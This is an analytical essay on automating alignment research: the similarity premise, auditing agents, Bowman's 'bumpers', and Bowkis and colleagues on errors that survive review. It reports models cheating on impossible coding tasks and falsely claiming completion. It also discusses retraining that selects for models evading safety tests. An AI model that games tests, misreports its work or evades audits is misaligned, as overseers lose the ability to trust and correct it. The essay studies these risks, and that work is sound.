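### Training agents to be understandable

So far, people can follow what the agents produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They suggest "legibility training" to keep agents' work understandable to people, but do not say what it would reward.

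Some evidence suggests that agents explain little partly because nobody asks them to explain more. Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should be useful for future research as well as accurate. On the two problems they tried, insights then added 10.0 and 7.9 points more to its overall score. Giving it the actual insight questions added 32.5 and 15.8 points, though that is close to showing it the test in advance. Geng and colleagues propose rewarding agents during training for testing their mechanisms and supporting their insights with experiments.

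If a judge rewards explanations that seem clear, training will favour agents that write persuasively, which makes the problem of plausible stories worse. It would be safer to reward an agent when a reader who has only the explanation can correctly predict where the method fails and which ablations will hurt it. Even then, an agent could do well on the predictions researchers know how to check while leaving out something they did not think to ask about. This kind of training also assumes that the method has an explanation short enough for a person to use.

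## Arguments about trusting methods beyond human checking

Anthropic gave its April 2026 agents the problem of weak-to-strong training partly because results on it can be scored. The company also hopes that a method that works across many domains could help train agents for "fuzzier" work that no program can score, such as scoping a research project. Such work has no known answers to check against, so anyone who used a discovered method there would be relying on its scores from other tasks.

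### The similarity premise

The reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The method recovered most of the performance gap on tasks with hidden labels.
2. The new task is like those tasks in every way that matters to the method.
3. The method will therefore recover most of the gap on the new task.

Researchers can check the first statement with fresh labelled data. They disagree about the second, the similarity premise.

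More testing supports this premise only up to a point. Suppose a method beats plain training on all 20 new datasets. If those datasets were a random sample of the tasks on which people want to use the method, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 14% of those tasks. Nobody can draw such a sample, because it would have to include tasks without correct labels. All 20 datasets come from tasks that people could answer, and the method may work only on such tasks.

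The premise can fail even between tasks that have labels, as the failed transfers to code and to a production model showed.

Some researchers respond by trying to make the test tasks more like the real ones, but critics think nobody can tell which similarities matter without knowing how the method works. Others want to catch failures early enough to undo them, so that less depends on the premise.

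### The case for measurable progress

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks (2025) says he wants a score for alignment auditing, the investigation of models for concerning behaviour or hidden goals. He compares the field with the design of model architectures, where researchers agree that the goal is to lower a model's prediction error for a given training budget. Alignment researchers have no such score. As a result, according to Marks, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few prominent people steer the field, and researchers learn whether a project succeeded mainly from how others receive the paper.

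His proposed number comes from AI agents that carry out audits. Researchers plant a problem in a model, let an agent investigate many times, and count how often it finds the problem. They repeat this with different tools to see which raise the success rate. In Anthropic's first experiment of this kind, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data seemed to help most. Someone who builds a tool for comparing two models could use the same procedure to measure whether it helps an agent discover, for instance, that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned in other ways.

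A planted problem works like a hidden label, since the researchers know the answer and the agent does not. Marks acknowledges that his proposal therefore also has to assume that planted problems resemble real ones. When he wrote, open-ended audits had only one high-quality test environment, so his team had to use it both to develop its agents and to test them. Building the model for that environment had taken the equivalent of one person working full-time for 8 to 12 months. He warns that techniques tested only on planted problems might not work on other problems. He would also test on problems discovered after a company had released a model, such as the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o. He claims only that auditing success has "the right shape" for a progress measure.

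Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, agrees with much of it but worries most about the similarity premise. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so provoking them into misbehaving reveals a lot. Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the systems that concern him most. A tool could therefore score well because of a weakness that later models lack.

Wen and colleagues would also judge research taste, a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying, by its results. They see little reason to value elegance for its own sake. For example, estimating how likely each weak label is to be correct sounds elegant but might do worse than simple self-distillation. In their own experiment, EM Posterior, which made a similar estimate, scored 0.78, while the less tidy combination of a probe and random changes to the student scored 0.93. Since agents can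 easily try so many ideas, Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

The agents' methods were also quicker to check than to invent, but Wen and colleagues checked only how each method works and what it scores on labelled data. Finding out whether a method would work without labels is just as hard when a person invented it. A person can confirm a flaw that someone points out, but has no similar way to confirm that no flaws were missed.

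### Managing without deep understanding

In the Anthropic essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman, who also led the sandwiching experiments, accepts that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time. He expects their knowledge to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering. He still thinks they can "muddle through" if they catch their mistakes.

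The name "bumpers" comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers fine-tune a model with ordinary methods, then audit it in several largely independent ways, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passes, they release it and continue to monitor it. Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably reach a model that shows no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

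A developer who follows this plan doesn't need to know in advance that a training method will work. But the plan works only if ordinary methods produce an aligned model reasonably often and at least one test catches each dangerous failure in time. Retraining until a model passes makes the second condition harder to meet, because it also selects for models that evade the tests.

To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose a developer has six tests. Each one passes a misaligned model 30% of the time and an aligned model every time. The developer retrains until a model passes all six. The table gives the chance that the final model is misaligned.

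| | Half of all attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| The six tests miss independently | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| 5% of misaligned models evade every test, and the tests miss the rest independently | 4.8% | 83% |

Six mediocre tests are very good protection if alignment is fairly easy and the tests fail for different reasons, and poor protection if neither is true. Bowman acknowledges that the protection depends on both conditions. He finds it plausible that a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed tests could repeat the process thousands of times without making the tests unreliable, but a handful of repetitions could be enough for a failure if the developer has only two or three tests and bad luck.

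Bowman limits the plan to early systems at about the level of human experts and expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. Weak-to-strong training is meant mainly for those later systems, so the essay does not support using a high-scoring method on them without understanding why it works. He hopes trustworthy automated researchers will have found better options by then.

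The bumpers may also miss failures caused by a bad weak-to-strong method. Suppose a student trained to judge research plans has instead learned to prefer long ones. It has no harmful intention for an interpretability audit to find, and it would not misbehave when provoked. It would just give bad advice, the kind of silent failure Canavan and colleagues warn about.

### The case for understanding

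In a reply to Marks's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" a contradiction in terms. He argues that great science introduces new concepts that no existing measure can compare with the old ones. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory or special relativity would solve. He also thinks alignment is a problem in large part because people in machine learning raise numbers without explaining how AI systems think. He wants junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment "better than anyone else does" rather than optimizing proxies that somebody else designed. He thinks a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people.

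Marks agrees about bad measures but says he proposed a particular one, which Ngo should criticize on its merits. He also thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to validate an insight. His example is the atomic bomb, which was convincing evidence that physicists understood the atom.

The bomb is a good example, but it was convincing partly because physicists had calculated from theory that such an explosion was possible before anyone built one. A PGR of 0.97 is weaker evidence of insight, because an agent can reach it by trying many methods and keeping the best. Ngo says the real measure of a science is whether it makes powerful new predictions. Marks's test and Ngo's are therefore compatible when somebody uses the insight to predict the success. The two tests can give different results in a search, because a search can succeed without anyone having predicted that it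 would.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a more general argument in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. A gears-level model describes the internal parts of a system and how they affect each other. The alternative is to treat the system as a black box, changing the inputs and keeping whatever works. Black-box work usually takes less effort and gives results right away. But those results can score well because of flaws in the measure of success, and they tend to stop working when conditions change. Gears-level knowledge takes more work at first, but people can reuse it on new problems, much as a factory keeps using a machine it has bought.

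Wentworth cites an experiment in which groups moved weights along a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error. But they hadn't learned how the wheel worked, because they had barely improved at predicting how untried settings would perform. Wentworth expects that people would learn more if they had to tune many different wheels quickly, though he did not test this. If he is right, a search across many tasks and pairs of models should produce methods that are easier to explain as well as more general. Wen and colleagues also recommend searching across several domains and datasets to improve generalization.

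Wentworth accepts that gears are sometimes not worth the effort. A company with six months of money left should optimize its advertisements rather than work on theory. If its audience changes, it can run new tests and optimize again. Researchers who take a weak-to-strong method to a task without labels can't do that, because they have no score to optimize. Black-box methods are normally good enough because they can be re-tuned, so his argument for gears is especially strong here.

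### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about the people who must judge research done by AI agents. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own), but argues that their research could still convince developers that a dangerous model is safe.

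A PGR is easy to compute, but someone must still decide what it implies about a model that people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues call this decision a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. They give several reasons why agents' errors on such tasks would be harder to find than human errors.

**Optimization pressure.** Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 97 errors and miss 23. If training then eliminates every obvious error but no subtle ones, reviewers find 2 errors and miss 18. The number of errors they find falls by 98%, which looks like a large improvement, but the number they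 miss falls by only 22%.

Agents may make "alien mistakes", which are mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

**Correlated evidence.** Ten studies might all suggest that a new model is safe. If each has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and they mislead whenever it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Transfer tests have the same weakness. Adding datasets will not reveal that a method depends on a quirk of one pair of Qwen models if every test uses that pair.

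Agents may eventually justify a method with concepts that people do not have, or with patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then be unable to identify a mistake.

Agents also produce a great deal of work, which may push reviewers to hurry. The evidence for all this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such tasks in 29% of cases. These figures show that models present bad work as good, but the developers caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about errors that nobody catches, which are hard to count almost by definition.

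Chen and colleagues, who rely on benchmarks to avoid this problem, concede that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They therefore largely agree with Bowkis and colleagues about what a benchmark can show. The two groups differ in emphasis. Chen and colleagues want to automate what is measurable now, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about what developers will infer from it.

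### What people can check their judgement against

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work, in which he includes improving weak-to-strong generalization, can be judged by whether it raises a number. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to ask whether an experiment was sensible and what it means, but they can run more experiments to find out. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, at least until after they need the answer. Carlsmith thinks humans have a good record in empirical science and a rather poor one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last a very long time.

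In research on weak-to-strong training, a search raises the performance gap recovered (PGR). Finding out why a method works is empirical, because researchers can remove a component or test a prediction about when the method will fail. Deciding whether a small model's errors resemble a person's errors about a superhuman system is partly conceptual, because no such system exists to test. The similarity premise depends on this judgement, so the most important step has the weakest check.

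Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't assess a physics textbook may still trust it because they know how competent physicists write and review one. For AI systems, he describes evaluating the process as a problem of understanding generalization, that is, whether a system that does good work where people can check it also does good work where they can't. Weak-to-strong researchers face the same question, so a reliable answer would help them too.

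He is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues. He thinks evaluating empirical alignment research is about as hard as evaluating research in biology or physics, and that people could automate empirical work first, then use it to improve their methods for evaluating the rest of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even empirical work is full of small judgements, such as which behaviours to test and how to present the results. They also think science has a good record because later work exposed earlier errors, and that alignment researchers may not get that chance. Who is right depends on how many serious errors experiments can expose before anyone deploys a dangerous model, and neither side has an estimate.

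### The comparison with medicine

A defender of score search can point out that doctors use treatments they do not understand. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Drug companies also test thousands of chemicals against some marker of a disease without a theory of which should work. Wentworth gives this practice as an example of black-box search.

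Medicine can use treatments without knowing why they work because people observe what happens to patients. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular beats predict sudden death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. Two of the drugs did suppress the beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. Doctors learned from the death counts that a good score on a proxy and a plausible mechanism had both been misleading.

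When a student's mistakes come to light later and do limited damage, a method with an unknown mechanism is much like aspirin. If a student judges whether programs are correct, some of the programs it approves will fail in use, and the developers can withdraw the student. Monitoring a released model is also like watching for rare side effects once a drug is on sale.

The comparison with drug trials holds less well for judging research plans, since a bad plan may take months to fail and the failure could have other causes. It does not hold where nobody ever learns the right answer, or where the first visible failure is a catastrophe. Drug trials also often test patients similar to the people who will take the drug, whereas weak-to-strong experiments leave out every task that people cannot answer.

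Wentworth's example of manioc shows how slow feedback can mislead people. The root contains cyanide, and people in South America, where it is native, had developed laborious steps that remove the poison, though they did not know the chemistry. When the Portuguese brought manioc to Africa, they left out these steps, which had no apparent purpose. People who ate it too often over many years became ill in a way that was hard to trace to the plant.

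Wentworth takes this as a warning against throwing away black-box knowledge just because nobody can explain it. Someone who judged each step by the taste of the next meal would have found it useless. Ablations carry the same risk, because an agent that removes every component with no effect on PGR may remove one that protects against something PGR does not measure.

### When the explanation is wrong

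Explanations often fail, which is a problem for advocates of understanding. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A small example from weak-to-strong research is CCS, which on some datasets seems to work for a different reason from the one its inventors emphasized.

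A correct explanation can also stop applying to larger models. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. It is more worrying that a method could work on small models and fail on larger ones. If a four-billion-parameter student improves on its supervisor because it has trouble copying the supervisor's errors, that explanation may not hold for a successor that predicts people very well.

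Researchers should trust an explanation more when its predictions come true and could easily have been wrong. Suppose they give an explanation a 20% chance of being right, and it predicts a failure that would occur 90% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. One successful prediction of this kind raises the chance to 43%, and three independent ones raise it to 87%. If the predicted result was equally likely whether the explanation is right or wrong, the chance stays at 20%.

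Researchers can score these predictions only on labelled tasks, so understanding narrows the similarity premise but does not remove it. They have to assume, for example, that the larger model still represents a certain signal and that the supervisor's errors don't follow it, rather than that two tasks are alike in every way that matters. They can measure some of this inside the larger model. They can also test the mechanism on increasingly large models to see whether its predictions get worse.

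### Positions in between

Few of these researchers want only scores or only explanations. Bowman relies on interpretability to detect problems, not to guarantee success. Marks would give interpretability tools to auditing agents and count how often the tools help. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thinks the most valuable work is building test models on which every existing technique fails, then finding a technique that clearly succeeds. He cares much less about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. His approach still relies on measurement, but a change from failure to clear success is unlikely to be luck and makes it easier to see what a technique contributes.

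Bowkis and colleagues propose studying generalization itself, because developers may have to train an agent on a task they can check in the hope that it improves at one they can't check. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it gets better at designing a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. The training can't be better than the existing tests, and nobody can directly measure whether the skill carried over. Developers need either a better way to judge performance on the second task or a theory that predicts when skills carry over.

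For the theory, they suggest learning theory and white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They do not spell out an experiment, but one could combine this suggestion with tests they propose elsewhere in the paper. Researchers would train several students on different checkable tasks, examine which internal features each student relies on, and use those features to predict which students will do well on a harder task. They would then test the predictions on a task that experts can judge but the weak supervisor cannot. They could also use research problems solved after the models' training data ended, because the answers exist but the models have not seen them. If the internal measurements predicted success better than the students' scores on the checkable tasks did, that would be evidence that understanding adds something scores do not provide. If they did not, the case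 for relying on scores and broad testing would be stronger.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to score an explanation of a whole body of research. One agent would condense many studies into a few new ones, designed to be as informative as possible. Another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict what the original ones concluded. People would have much less to check and fewer overlapping sources of error to disentangle. A good score would show that the new studies preserve the content of the originals, but if the originals share a false assumption, the new studies could reproduce it perfectly.
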